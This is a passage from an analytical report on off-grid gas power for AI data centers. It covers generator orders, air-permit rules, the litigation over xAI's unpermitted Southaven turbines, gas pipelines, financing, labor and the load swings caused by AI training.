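| Firm equipment orders | 75 GW | Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Permitted, Texas only | About 26 GW | Thomas, November 2026 |
| Running by the end of 2026, United States | About 3 GW of IT power | Holbrook and colleagues, forecast |

The last figure is in different units from the others. Allowing for cooling and spare machines, 3 GW of IT power needs perhaps 4 to 5.5 GW of generators, or 5% to 7% of the capacity on order.

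Holbrook, Pandey and their colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this market to investors and equipment suppliers. Its customers want early news of growth, and the firm is proud of having predicted the boom. It also has access to order details that few outsiders see. Cleanview sells similar data but has been more skeptical about OpenAI's sites.

The 75 GW figure is hard to confirm. GE Vernova attributes about 23 GW of its orders and reservations to data centers. If all of that were for on-site plants, other makers would still need to hold more than 50 GW. That is a lot for companies the size of INNIO, or for Bloom, which has 3.8 GW of bookings in SemiAnalysis's own records. But orders can cover several years of production, and there are now many suppliers. The total also fits reasonably well with Cleanview's first count, which found equipment deals at about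 two thirds of the projects.

Even if the orders are real, some of the machines may never power a data center. Holbrook and colleagues describe speculators who pay deposits on turbines without a site for them, and a resale market supplied partly by failed projects. In one resale whose price is public, a buyer took over a turbine slot at 16% above its fixed price, or 46% above once all costs were included. Failed projects may therefore free machines for the largest campuses to buy.

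The operating figure of 3 GW is more credible. Colossus 2 alone has 1,246 MW of IT power, which would account for about 40% of that figure if the site runs entirely on its own turbines. However, Holbrook and colleagues forecast 3 GW by the end of the year in one passage and describe it as already running in another. Thomas found that operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October 2026, while capacity under construction roughly quadrupled.

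SemiAnalysis expects operating capacity to at least double every year for several years. Doubling every year from 3 GW would bring it to 48 GW of IT power by the end of 2030. The 75 GW of generators on order could serve only about 41 GW at Shackelford's ratio of engine capacity to IT power. To grow that fast, developers would have to receive and use everything they have ordered so far, and order more.

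The buyers now include most of the large AI and cloud companies. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW of on-site capacity in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Google, which had been reluctant, is installing 930 MW of off-grid aeroderivative turbines at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas. It also plans 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming, alongside more than 1 GW of heavy-duty turbines. Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation.

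### Bridge power and permanent islands

When the grid connection arrives, a campus can keep its bridge generators as backup instead of buying separate diesel generators, which recovers some of the extra cost. Until then, a campus that is training models can run with fewer spare generators, because a training run can restart from a saved copy after an outage.

A new AI campus planned near Midland, Texas, would depend on its own power plant for at least a year, and perhaps much longer. *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on-site power for an unnamed AI company should start in the last quarter of 2027, and that a grid connection of up to 800 MW could follow in 2029 at the earliest. The generators will come from ERock, a Houston company, according to *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Proctor,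 2026).

Engines and aeroderivative turbines suit this plan because they can start within about ten minutes when the grid fails. Fuel cells don't suit it because they have to be very hot to work. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis told Latitude Media that Bloom's take about two days to reach full output from cold. An owner who later gets a grid connection would have to keep the fuel cells running or move them elsewhere.

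Some campuses may never connect to the grid. Shackelford has no public plans to do so, and VoltaGrid and other suppliers argue that their customers don't need to. The difficulty with staying off the grid is reliability. The American grid has been available 99.93% of the time on average, or all but about six hours a year. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects plan for 99% or 99.9% availability, or 88 or 9 hours a year without power, and expect to cut those hours by a factor of ten if they connect later.

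A small grid connection, such as PJM's planned firm contract demand, can be a compromise. But a 1,000 MW campus with 1,200 MW of its own generators and the right to import 250 MW from the grid would still have to shed at least 750 MW of load if all its generators failed.

Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it used grid power first and on-site power came second. Meta put some of its tents on land between two data centers that already had substations. It had no time to build a third substation, so it ran a medium-voltage line from the existing two. The combined grid connection was no bigger than before, so the new computers might have had to shut down on the hottest days of summer. Eliahou Ontiveros described this to Latitude Media as a temporary solution until Meta had gas plants on the site.

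Williams, a pipeline company, is building those plants. Pandey and colleagues list the machines at one of them, Socrates South, which is meant to deliver 200 MW.

| Machine | Number | Size of each (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 250 turbine | 3 | 23 | 69 |
| Solar Titan 130 turbine | 9 | 16.5 | 148.5 |
| Siemens SGT-400 turbine | 3 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
| Caterpillar 3520 engine | 15 | 3.1 | 46.5 |

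The total capacity is just under 307 MW, 53% more than the plant has to deliver. The turbines run steadily, and the engines start if a turbine fails. The engines have just enough capacity to replace two of the largest turbines. Four models from three product lines require four sets of spare parts and service schedules, which makes maintenance harder. Pandey and colleagues think Williams bought whatever it could get on time.

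Whether on-site power is faster is still disputed. Cleanview notes that the first campus to reach a gigawatt, New Carlisle, runs on grid power. It was four months quicker than Abilene, which started with both on-site gas and the grid, but Colossus 2, which used its own turbines, was much quicker than either. The comparison also makes grid power look faster because it leaves out any time a developer spent securing a connection before clearing the land. Pandey and colleagues say that the large sites opening in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. A developer starting now would join a much longer queue.

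## Air permits and the xAI turbines at Memphis and Southaven

A developer who generates power on site can avoid the grid queue, but a large gas plant needs an air permit, and federal law requires the developer to get it before construction starts. Gas turbines and engines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, as well as carbon monoxide, fine particles and formaldehyde. Elon Musk's AI company xAI ran turbines without air permits for both of its Memphis campuses, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. A federal court is now considering whether that was legal at the plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies Colossus 2. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI. (Calculations and time intervals in this section that have no named source are this report's own.)

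### How an air permit works

States issue most air permits, under plans that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. The first step is to work out the plant's potential to emit, which is the tons of each pollutant it would release if it ran nonstop at full output for a year. A developer can lower that number by accepting a binding limit on running hours, fuel or emissions. The final figure determines whether the plant gets minor or major review.

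| Potential to emit (tons a year of one pollutant) | Where the air meets the federal standard | Where the air fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Minor review | Minor review, except in the smoggiest areas |
| 100 to 250 | Minor review for engines and simple-cycle turbines, major review for large combined-cycle plants | Major review |
| 250 or more | Major review | Major review |

In a minor review, the state checks that the plant won't push local air pollution over a federal standard and writes emission limits into the permit. This usually takes a few months. A plant that can emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year also needs a federal operating permit, but its owner can apply for that after the plant starts running.

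Major review requires much more. The developer has to model how the pollution will spread, show that it won't cause a breach of the standards, and let the public comment. The plant must also use the best available control technology, which means cutting emissions as far as the state considers achievable after weighing the cost. The Clean Air Act gives officials a year to decide once they have a complete application. Preparing the application takes months more, so a developer should typically allow 12 to 18 months in total.

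The rules are stricter where the air already fails a standard. The plant must match the lowest emission rate that any similar plant has achieved, regardless of cost. The developer must also obtain offsets, which are emission cuts from other polluters in the area. In places with severe smog, major review can start at 50, 25 or 10 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

Almost any gigawatt gas plant would exceed these limits. Its yearly nitrogen oxide emissions, in tons, are:

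Heat input (million Btu per hour) × emission rate (pounds per million Btu) × 8,760 hours ÷ 2,000 pounds per ton

Simple-cycle turbines producing 1 GW at 38% efficiency burn about 9,000 million Btu of gas an hour. If they limit nitrogen oxides only by controlling combustion, their exhaust might contain 25 parts per million, or 0.092 pounds per million Btu. Running all year, the plant could emit 9,000 × 0.092 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000, or about 3,600 tons, more than 14 times the 250-ton threshold for major review. At that rate, a 70 MW plant would reach the threshold.

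Selective catalytic reduction can remove most of this pollution. Operators inject ammonia into the exhaust and pass the mixture over a catalyst, which turns the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Even if this cut the concentration of nitrogen oxides to 2 parts per million, the 1 GW plant could still emit about 290 tons a year. To avoid major review, a developer would have to promise to run the plant less, which is hard for a campus that needs power all year.

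### Colossus 1

In 2024 xAI set up Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it largely with rented mobile turbines. The company relied on a rule that allowed temporary machines to run for up to 364 days. The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reported that more than 30 turbines had powered the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the turbines, puts the number at 35 or more.

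The Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, about six months after xAI applied and ten months after the campus began running. The NAACP, a national civil rights organization, and the local group Young, Gifted & Green appealed the permit. The county's air pollution board rejected the appeal by six votes to one in December 2025.

Meanwhile, the grid had taken over part of the load. With the extra supply xAI had requested by May 2025, the grid could provide 300 MW of the 330 to 390 MW that the campus needs at full load. The turbines had served as bridge power, as intended, and by the time xAI had a permit, it no longer depended on them for a fast start.

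### The Southaven plant

xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 in a different state from the computers. In July 2025, its subsidiary MZX Tech bought land in Southaven, just across the state line from the Memphis campus. Emails and letters in the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the present lawsuit, show how quickly the project moved. On July 25, an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the company's plans for turbines. The department replied on July 29, and three turbines were on the site by August 1.

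*xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) explains that the department told xAI it didn't need permits. The department counted the turbines as mobile because each sat on a trailer, and as temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. The NAACP replies that none of the fifteen exemptions in Mississippi's rules is for temporary use. The rules do exempt mobile sources, but the NAACP says "mobile sources" means vehicles and machines that work while moving.

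The number of temporary turbines grew much faster than xAI's first plans suggested. In August 2025 its consultants told the state to expect 16.

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | NAACP |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | NAACP |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 | NAACP |
| May 2026 | 33 | Earthjustice |
| Mid-July 2026 | 59 | Stanciuc |
| Late July 2026 | 69 | Gaffney |

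The May figure of 33 is the earlier 27 turbines plus six new ones mentioned in *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported a count of 59, based on regulators' emails, in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. State officials had counted 69 by the end of that month, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, which puts the plant's capacity at about 1,775 MW. In a year, the plant had grown from three turbines to one of the largest power plants in Mississippi.

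#### The plaintiffs' claims about pollution

The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines, which total 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold. That is about 3,400 tons per gigawatt, close to the 3,600 tons calculated above, so the estimate looks reasonable for turbines with modest controls. Fourteen of the turbines had or were getting selective catalytic reduction. The other 13, which made up 63% of the capacity, had only water injection, which cools the flame.

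The NAACP also estimates 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. The formaldehyde estimate is above the 10 tons of a single hazardous pollutant at which a plant falls under a separate set of strict rules. A later allegation, in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, is of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which would fit the larger number of turbines. All these figures are for what the plant could emit in a year of constant running, so actual emissions may have been lower.

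According to Earthjustice, the nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is about a mile away. The complaint links the pollutants to asthma, heart problems and some cancers, and describes neighbors who now spend less time outdoors. It doesn't show that the plant has made any particular person ill, and the court has made no finding on that. Residents have filed a separate proposed class action over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

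### EPA's January 2026 rule

In January 2026, the EPA issued new emission standards for gas turbines and rejected the idea that portable ones could avoid permits. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* describes drone footage showing Southaven turbines still running without permits nearly two weeks later.

The reasoning depends on the Clean Air Act's distinction between mobile and stationary engines. Engines that propel vehicles, and some other movable machines, come under separate federal rules and don't need a state construction permit. But the NAACP points out that the Act treats anything covered by the federal standards for new industrial equipment as stationary. Those standards already applied to gas turbines, including turbines mounted on a vehicle to make them movable. On that reading, a turbine generating electricity on a trailer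 was never a mobile source, and EPA confirmed an existing rule more than it created a new one.

EPA's new standards set a looser nitrogen oxide limit for temporary turbines, which are those that stay in one place for no more than 24 months. This limit applies to each turbine's exhaust and doesn't excuse the owner from getting a permit for the plant.

### The permit for 41 turbines

In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board voted unanimously to let MZX Tech build a permanent plant of 41 turbines with about 1.2 GW of capacity. The Mississippi Free Press reported that these were supposed to replace the 27 temporary turbines. Instead, the temporary fleet more than doubled over the next four months.

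The permanent plant should be much cleaner for its size than the temporary turbines. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* cites xAI's application for annual emissions of more than 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants and more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases. The harmful pollutants come to about 1,100 tons per gigawatt, compared with around 5,000 tons per gigawatt for the temporary turbines, based on the NAACP's estimates. The two totals may not cover exactly the same pollutants, but the gap is large enough to suggest that getting a permit first would have meaningfully reduced air pollution.

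Opponents challenged the permit as well. In a statement on the appeal, the NAACP argues that the state should have required offsets because the Memphis area fails the federal smog standard. Southaven's county officially meets federal air standards, so the ordinary form of major review applies there. But the NAACP says that monitors have measured too much ozone for several years, and that Mississippi's rules require offsets wherever this happens, regardless of official status. It also cites a study that estimated the health damage from the permanent turbines' particle pollution at $30 to $44 million a year.

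Mississippi's permit board heard two days of testimony in November and upheld the permit for the Southaven turbines, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026). The result wasn't surprising, because the board was reviewing its own decision. Opponents can still go to a state court.

SpaceXAI agreed with the state in July to remove its temporary turbines at Southaven, according to Nguyen's *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (2026). Begeek's *SpaceXAI promet enfin de retirer ses turbines litigieuses d’ici 2027* (2026) reports that removal was to start in August 2026 and finish by July 2027.

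The agreed removal schedule may be a smaller concession than it sounds, because it roughly matches the 12-month exemption that the state had already given. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, so their 12 months ran out just as the removals were due to begin. A turbine that arrived in July 2026 would reach 12 months in July 2027.

The removals could still leave the campus short of power. Colossus 2 may need 1.5 to 1.7 GW at full load, more than the 41 permitted turbines can produce even if none breaks down. The campus is also growing. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) quotes Musk as expecting one new building to start by the end of November and another in December. SpaceXAI will have to get more power from the grid, obtain permits for more turbines or run its computers below full load.

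### The lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters, usually after giving 60 days' notice. The NAACP sent its notice in February 2026 and sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in northern Mississippi in April. It wants the court to shut down the unpermitted turbines until they have permits, require pollution controls and impose civil penalties. In May it asked for an emergency order to stop the pollution while the case continued.

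#### The company's and the governments' positions

In June xAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that the state had classed the turbines as mobile and exempt, and that the NAACP had no right to sue on behalf of its members. It also argued that only the executive branch can enforce federal law, which would make all such citizen suits unconstitutional. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) notes that other companies have made the constitutional argument, and that the Supreme Court declined to hear two of those cases in 2025.

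The Department of Justice sided with xAI. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, it asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then have the case dismissed with prejudice, which would stop the NAACP from bringing the same claims again. The department said that shutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work.

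Mississippi also supported xAI. Governor Tate Reeves asked the judge to protect state and national interests, and cited about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Amy Miller (2026) reports in *DOJ, Mississippi recast xAI pollution suit as fight over citizen enforcement* that the state and the Justice Department argue citizens shouldn't use the courts to undermine what they call cooperative federalism, the arrangement in which states carry out federal environmental law. Earthjustice considers the national security argument a cover for protecting a wealthy company.

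#### What the court has decided

Judge Debra Brown has ruled against the federal government and xAI. On October 19 she decided that EPA's administrator could join the case but could not end it over the NAACP's objection, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government had appealed in September, before she ruled. She held that the appeal was premature, and the appeals court refused to pause the case.

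On October 30 she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) gives her conclusions as quoted by CNBC:

- The NAACP has the right to sue under the Clean Air Act.
- The turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air plan.
- The Act's provision for citizen suits is constitutional.

The ruling on mobile sources hurts xAI most because it removes the state's main stated reason for requiring no permits. The judge accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but said the view didn't bind the court. The company's reliance on the state may still help it if the court sets a penalty.

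#### What it has not decided

The court has let the NAACP's lawsuit proceed but has not found that xAI broke the law. The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* describes the October 30 ruling as finding that the plant "likely" violated state air rules, which goes further than the conclusions CNBC quoted. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. The NAACP still has to prove how much the turbines could emit and which permits they needed.

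The court has not ordered any penalty or pollution controls, or granted the emergency order that the NAACP requested in May, and no ruling so far has stopped a turbine. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports that the government filed a claim against the NAACP in late October, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit after all. An appeals court could eventually reverse any of Judge Brown's rulings.

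### How much time xAI gained

The Southaven plant was producing power within four months of the land purchase. A thermal camera showed at least nine of its turbines running on October 31, 2025, and some may have started weeks earlier. By December 11 the consultants reported that all of the first 18 were operational, with a combined capacity of about 400 MW.

If xAI had waited for the March 2026 permit and then installed turbines at the same speed, it would have had first power around June 2026, about eight months later than it did. This assumes the state would have processed the application just as quickly. If the permit had taken a more typical 12 to 18 months, first power would have come between October 2026 and April 2027, 12 to 18 months later than it did.

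Even the shorter delay, eight months, would have cost around $1.3 billion by leaving hardware idle. The first 27 turbines could power roughly 380 MW of computing hardware, which loses about $2 billion of value a year.

The possible penalties are harder to estimate because they depend on how the court counts violations. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated the whole plant as a single violation, the maximum would be $45 million for a year of operation. If it counted each of the first 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, or more for the larger fleet. Courts can impose much less than the maximum. Unless the court counts every turbine separately and sets a penalty near the maximum, xAI will have gained more from starting early than it pays in fines.

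Mississippi's own penalties are smaller still. SpaceXAI told investors that it might have to pay up to $6.1 million for starting construction of its Southaven data centers without water permits (Daily Press, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*, 2026), which is the value that a gigawatt of idle hardware loses in about ten hours.

### Whether another developer could do the same

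The legal risk is higher now than in July 2025. EPA has said that portable turbines need permits, and a federal judge has ruled that a state's assurance doesn't settle whether they do. Before the October rulings, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that private groups can sue even where state officials have approved a project. Judge Brown's decision doesn't bind judges in other states, whose air plans may differ. But she relied on federal definitions that Mississippi had adopted, so other courts may well find her reasoning persuasive.

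Mississippi approved the Southaven turbines, and the federal government has tried to end the only major lawsuit against them, brought by the NAACP, instead of enforcing EPA's rule. The fleet grew from 27 turbines to 69 in the more than eight months between the NAACP's notice and the ruling that its claims could proceed. A company with cooperative officials and enough money to pay a fine could get a large campus running before a court stopped it. A facility cap would have the same weakness if governments enforced it only through lawsuits after construction.

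Musk appears to want more trailer-mounted turbines. *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company* (Morales, 2026) reported in July that Musk had bought APR Energy, which owns over a gigawatt of them. He could run them with permits or use them as backup. Smaller developers would find it harder to run turbines without permits, because they borrow against their projects and a lender is unlikely to finance a power plant that a judge might shut down.

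Most developers also have less to gain from skipping the permit than xAI did. Rented turbines reached Southaven within days of the state's letter, so the permit would have been the slowest step. A developer that has to order new turbines and applies for its air permit at the same time will probably have the permit before the turbines arrive, even after a major review.

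## Pipelines, crews and running without the grid

A developer with an air permit and generators on order still needs gas, money, workers and a way to keep the electricity steady. Any of these can delay first power by months. A late gas pipeline is one reason why finished buildings at OpenAI's Stargate campus in New Mexico have no electricity. (Calculations below that have no named source are this reference's own.)

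### Gas supply

The gas a plant burns in a day depends on its output and efficiency:

Gas per day (million Btu) = output (MW) × 24 hours × 3.412 ÷ efficiency

A 1 GW plant running at 40% efficiency burns about 205,000 million Btu of gas a day, or roughly 0.2 billion cubic feet. Fuel cells at 50% efficiency would need 164,000 million Btu, and a combined-cycle plant at 60% would need 136,000 million. The largest interstate pipelines carry well over a billion cubic feet a day, but other customers have usually reserved much of that capacity.

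A campus therefore needs firm capacity on a main pipeline, and usually a new branch line, called a lateral, to the site. The pipeline company can cut interruptible service when the pipe is full. Gas contracts are a good test of whether a project is serious. Holbrook and colleagues found that the Nexus Hubbard campus had contracted for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 MW of engines, while its pending air permit covered 5,230 MW.

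Four recent pipeline projects give an idea of costs and schedules. The Green Chile lateral is for the New Mexico campus (Federal Register, 2026), and the Franklin Farms lateral will supply the power plants behind Meta's Hyperion campus (Holbrook and colleagues). A third lateral will supply a new power station in Tennessee (Marcellus Drilling News, *Tennessee Gas Pipeline*) with a capacity of 1,450 MW (Oil & Gas Journal, *FERC issues natural gas project approvals, extension*). The longest of the four is Boardwalk's $1.1 billion pipeline, which will carry gas to the Southeast (Marcellus Drilling News, *FERC Approves $1.1B Boardwalk Pipe to Flow M-U Gas to Southeast*, 2026).

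| Pipeline | Length (miles) | Diameter (inches) | Cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Chile, New Mexico | 18 | 24 | $60 million | Filed January 2026, due February 2027 |
| Franklin Farms, Louisiana | 13 | 36 | Not given | Filed July 2026, due February 2028 |
| Cumberland, Tennessee | 32 | 30 | $235 million | In service since May 2026 |
| Kosciusko Junction, Mississippi | 111 | 36 | $1.1 billion | Approved September 2026, due April 2028 at the earliest |

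Even the 13-mile lateral in Louisiana will take 19 months from the federal filing to first gas, not counting the time the company spent choosing a route. The line will carry a billion cubic feet a day, about three times what Entergy's 2.3 GW of plants for Hyperion would burn, which leaves Meta plenty of room to expand.

Texas is quicker because a line that stays inside the state mostly needs approval from one agency, the Texas Railroad Commission. Crusoe filed for its own 16-inch line to the plant at Abilene. But the owner of a purely private line can't force anyone to sell land, so a single landowner who refuses can make the owner reroute it.

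#### Gas by truck

Trucks can deliver compressed gas while a campus waits for its pipeline. Oracle has run a data center near Salt Lake City this way for over a year, at about four times the price of pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

The owner of an AI campus can afford that price. If pipeline gas costs $4 per million Btu, running 100 MW of fuel cells for a year would take $24 million of pipeline gas or $96 million of trucked gas. The extra $72 million is much less than the $400 million in value that computers needing 100 MW of facility power lose by sitting idle for a year.

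The number of trucks is a bigger problem. If a large trailer holds 400 million Btu, 100 MW of fuel cells would need 41 deliveries a day. A gigawatt would need 410, or one every three and a half minutes. Trucks can probably get the first building or two of a large campus running, but they can't replace its pipeline.

### Lenders, tenants and developers

An off-grid plant is hard to finance because lenders, tenants and developers wait for one another. Lenders want a long contract with a tenant who can pay, and the tenant won't sign without a credible start date. The developer can't offer that date without paying deposits on equipment, which is hard to do without a loan. Meanwhile, other buyers take the factory slots and delivery dates slip further.

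A deposit of 20% to 25% on 1.3 GW of heavy-duty turbines would be $230 to $290 million, because the turbines would cost about $1.2 billion at $900 per kilowatt. A developer could apply for a grid connection of the same size in SPP for $335,000. Many of the people who made money finding sites with grid connections therefore can't do the same with off-grid sites.

Holbrook and colleagues describe a few ways around this. Musk's company built its own plant for Colossus 2, most likely with shareholders' money, so it needed neither a tenant nor a lender. Some developers build the data center and the power plant and charge the tenant for both, commonly at more than $20 million per megawatt. Elsewhere, including at some of Oracle's Stargate sites, the tenant signs separate contracts for the building and the power, and may still have to pay for a building it can't use if the power is late.

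Holbrook and colleagues expect financing to get easier, partly because developers are learning and partly because cheap grid connections for gigawatt sites no longer exist. They are probably right about projects with a large AI or cloud company as the customer, but smaller developers may still fail to raise the money.

### Electrical equipment and crews

Generators need transformers, switchgear and controls that make hundreds of machines work as one plant. Data centers use much of the same medium-voltage equipment, so a campus with its own power plant needs more of it just as other data center developers are buying it too.

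The same is true of electricians. Holbrook and colleagues put the shortage of data center construction workers at 288,000 in 2027, though this estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's own labor model and the real gap could be quite different. Electricians work about 30% of the hours on a site, and SemiAnalysis expects that share to approach 40% by 2030 as liquid cooling adds work. Having factories assemble the mechanical and electrical rooms cuts labor on the site by about 63% and the hours of licensed electricians by about 85%. Some of that work moves to the factory, where the employer can train people for narrower tasks.

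The power plant itself needs a smaller crew. A 1,875 MW combined-cycle plant at Guernsey, Ohio, had close to 1,000 construction workers at its peak, and a 546 MW plant in California had 283, or about half a worker per megawatt in each case. But combined-cycle plants need boilermakers to install the equipment that makes steam, and the United States has only 10,200 of them. They also need pipe welders whose welds can pass X-ray inspection.

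Reciprocating engines need electricians and millwrights (the mechanics who install and align heavy machines) but not boilermakers. Fuel cells need none of the scarce trades, which is another reason developers like them.

Engines also need technicians for as long as they run. An engine on Caterpillar's illustrative schedule needs work on its cylinder heads and other upper parts after 20,000 hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. If the Shackelford engines followed that schedule, with 480 running at any time, technicians would do the 20,000-hour service an average of 210 times a year. But the work would be uneven. If all 620 engines started within a year of each other, they would all come due for that service over about a year, starting roughly three years later, and the staff would have to service 12 a week.

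Some manufacturers now supply workers along with the machines. Bloom Energy does most of the installation and maintenance of its fuel cells and trains its own staff. ERock uses small engines derived from truck engines, which are simpler to install and repair. These companies can promise a start date with more confidence, but they have to hire fast enough to keep up with their sales.

### Why demand swings

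A campus without a grid connection has to match supply and demand by itself at every moment. This is unusually hard when the campus trains AI models. Each chip works on its share of a batch of data, then exchanges results with the others before the next step. The chips draw close to full power while calculating and much less while exchanging data. Because they do this in unison, the whole building's demand rises and falls within milliseconds.

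*AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes other causes of swings in demand. Demand can fall almost to zero for a few milliseconds while the system saves a copy of the model. A network fault can leave the chips waiting for several seconds. When a long training run ends, demand may drop and stay low until another job starts.

Meta reported power swings of tens of megawatts when it trained its Llama 3 model on 24,000 H100 chips, a cluster with only about 30 MW of IT power. At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues. If the site was drawing 140 MW, as it did soon after opening, those jumps were 7% to 14% of its load.

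Generators can't adjust their fuel supply that quickly. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give ramp rates of 5 to 50 MW a minute for fossil-fuel plants. At 50 MW a minute, a plant changes its output by only 0.4 MW in half a second. Over such short periods, the plant depends on the momentum of its spinning parts. When demand jumps, they slow down and give up some of their energy, and the frequency of the electricity falls below its normal 60 cycles a second (60 Hz). The speed of the change is:

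Change in frequency (Hz per second) = 60 × mismatch (MW) ÷ (2 × inertia constant × generator capacity in MW)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds that the energy in the generators' spinning parts could supply their full output. Four seconds is a reasonable figure for gas turbines. A sudden mismatch of 20 MW would then change the frequency of a 200 MW plant by 0.75 Hz per second. On a grid with 500 GW of similar generators running, the change would be a negligible 0.0003 Hz per second.

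A sudden stop in training is worse. If a run failed at a campus with 1,200 MW of turbines and demand fell by 600 MW, the frequency would rise by nearly 4 Hz per second. Within half a second, it could be high enough for protective equipment to start disconnecting generators.

Small, repeated swings can also damage the machines. A turbine's shaft twists slightly whenever the load changes, and if the changes come at the shaft's natural frequency, the twisting builds up and the metal wears out sooner. Deep swings can also make it harder to comply with the air permit, because a modern low-emission gas turbine's nitrogen oxide emissions jump when it drops below roughly half of its full output, or about 35% with upgrades.

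### Batteries, spinning machines and software

The quickest remedy is software that has the chips do useless calculations during pauses so that their power use stays level. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year at a gigawatt site. An AI company could easily afford that, but software can't help if the computers fail.

Batteries can absorb or release hundreds of megawatts within seconds without wasting most of the energy. Musk's company installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries in the first phase at Colossus 1 after its turbines had trouble keeping up with changes in demand. Liberty Energy, a supplier of on-site power, said in July 2026 that its data center clients had on average half as much battery power as gas generating capacity.

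Batteries are less useful in a short circuit. A turbine or engine briefly delivers five to ten times its normal current into the fault, which trips the circuit breakers. The electronics in batteries and fuel cells limit the current to 1.2 to 2 times normal, so ordinary breakers may not trip. A synchronous condenser, a large machine that spins without burning fuel, can help by supplying both momentum and fault current. A set of condensers for a 1 GW data center would cost $10 to $20 million at the size modeled in a Texas grid study, less than half a percent of the cost of an off-grid plant.

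The New Mexico campus would test all of this at a new scale because its fuel cells have no spinning parts. Bloom pairs them with supercapacitors, which store less energy than batteries but release it faster. Holbrook and colleagues put the ratio at about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells, so 2.45 GW of fuel cells would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors. The largest precedent is 58 MW.

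A grid connection solves most of these problems, but a large enough campus can disturb the grid. Engineers at ERCOT calculated in 2025 that the Texas grid would become dangerously unstable if it suddenly lost 2.6 GW of demand, or 2 GW in West Texas alone. A single campus of that size could cause such a loss by switching to its backup generators during a brief voltage dip. A developer building one there would probably have to prove that its equipment can stay connected during such a dip, or split the campus so that it can't all disconnect at once.

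### What an outage costs

For a training run, the number of interruptions can matter more than the total hours of downtime that an uptime target of 99% or 99.9% allows. After each interruption, the operator has to restart the computers and repeat any work done since the last saved copy.

Suppose each outage adds an hour and a half of restarting and repeated work to the time without power. A 99% target allows 88 hours without power a year. If those hours came in ten long outages, a tenant would lose 103 hours, or 1.2% of the year. If they came in 500 short ones, it would lose 838 hours, or nearly 10%. A 99% target therefore does little to limit a tenant's losses unless the contract also limits the number of interruptions. A company that serves customers from the site has to send their requests to another site during an outage or turn them away.

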